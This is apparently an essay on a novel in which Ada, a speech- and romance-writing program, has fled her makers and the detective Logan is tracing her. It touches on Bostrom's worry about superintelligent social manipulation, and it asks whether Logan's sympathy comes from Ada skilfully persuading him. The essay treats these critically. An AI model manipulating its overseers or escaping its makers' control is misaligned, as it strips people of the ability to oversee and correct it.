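Société de Lecture does not report Ada or Logan answering the question of what machine-written articles and speeches would do to democracy. Bostrom has a different worry, that a single superintelligence could use social manipulation, among other powers, to achieve its own goal. Even if a speechwriting program stayed in its room and did exactly what its client asked, candidates and newspaper owners could harm democracy by ordering any number of persuasive texts, each fitted to its audience, at almost no cost.

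Politicians already rely on human speechwriters, and Guilet, writing about the novel, stresses how mechanical much of that writing is. But a human ghostwriter is slow and expensive, can refuse a job, and may tell a journalist about it afterwards. A campaign that replaced its writers with Ada would lose all of these checks.

Bello's interview on Remarquable suggests why he might take this seriously. He said he sometimes had the impression that reason was losing ground in the world. He also said that writers carry readers along with good stories rather than with reason, and that good stories spread like viruses. He was talking about novelists and national myths, but a machine that could produce such stories to order would have the same hold on people. Logan's conversations with Ada are in effect a small test of this on one person.

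Logan's doubt about whether he should find Ada might be a fair moral judgement. An adult who leaves home commits no crime, and American police who trace her will usually not tell her family where she is unless she agrees. If Ada is a person, Logan would be applying the same rule to her. If she is stolen property, he should return her to the firm, though the case would then belong to a different kind of detective. According to the publisher's description, his doubt comes from what he learns about "the powers and dangers of technology", which may include what the firm would do with her.

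It might equally be the success of a persuasive machine. Logan's sincerity can't settle this, because a man whom Ada had skilfully won over would also feel that good reasons had convinced him. A better test would be to have a colleague who had never spoken to her read a dull summary of her case. The rule about adults who leave home would pass that test. The claim that Ada is somebody would be less convincing, since it rests largely on her jokes and her feeling for other people's moods, and her makers would want both in a program that writes romances, whether or not she was somebody. The moral case for leaving her alone is therefore weakest at the step where her talents would help her most. Logan could be right about her, but he is badly placed to know it. Bello was also cautious on this point, and told Gauthier that he could not yet predict where empathy between a person and a program would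 lead.
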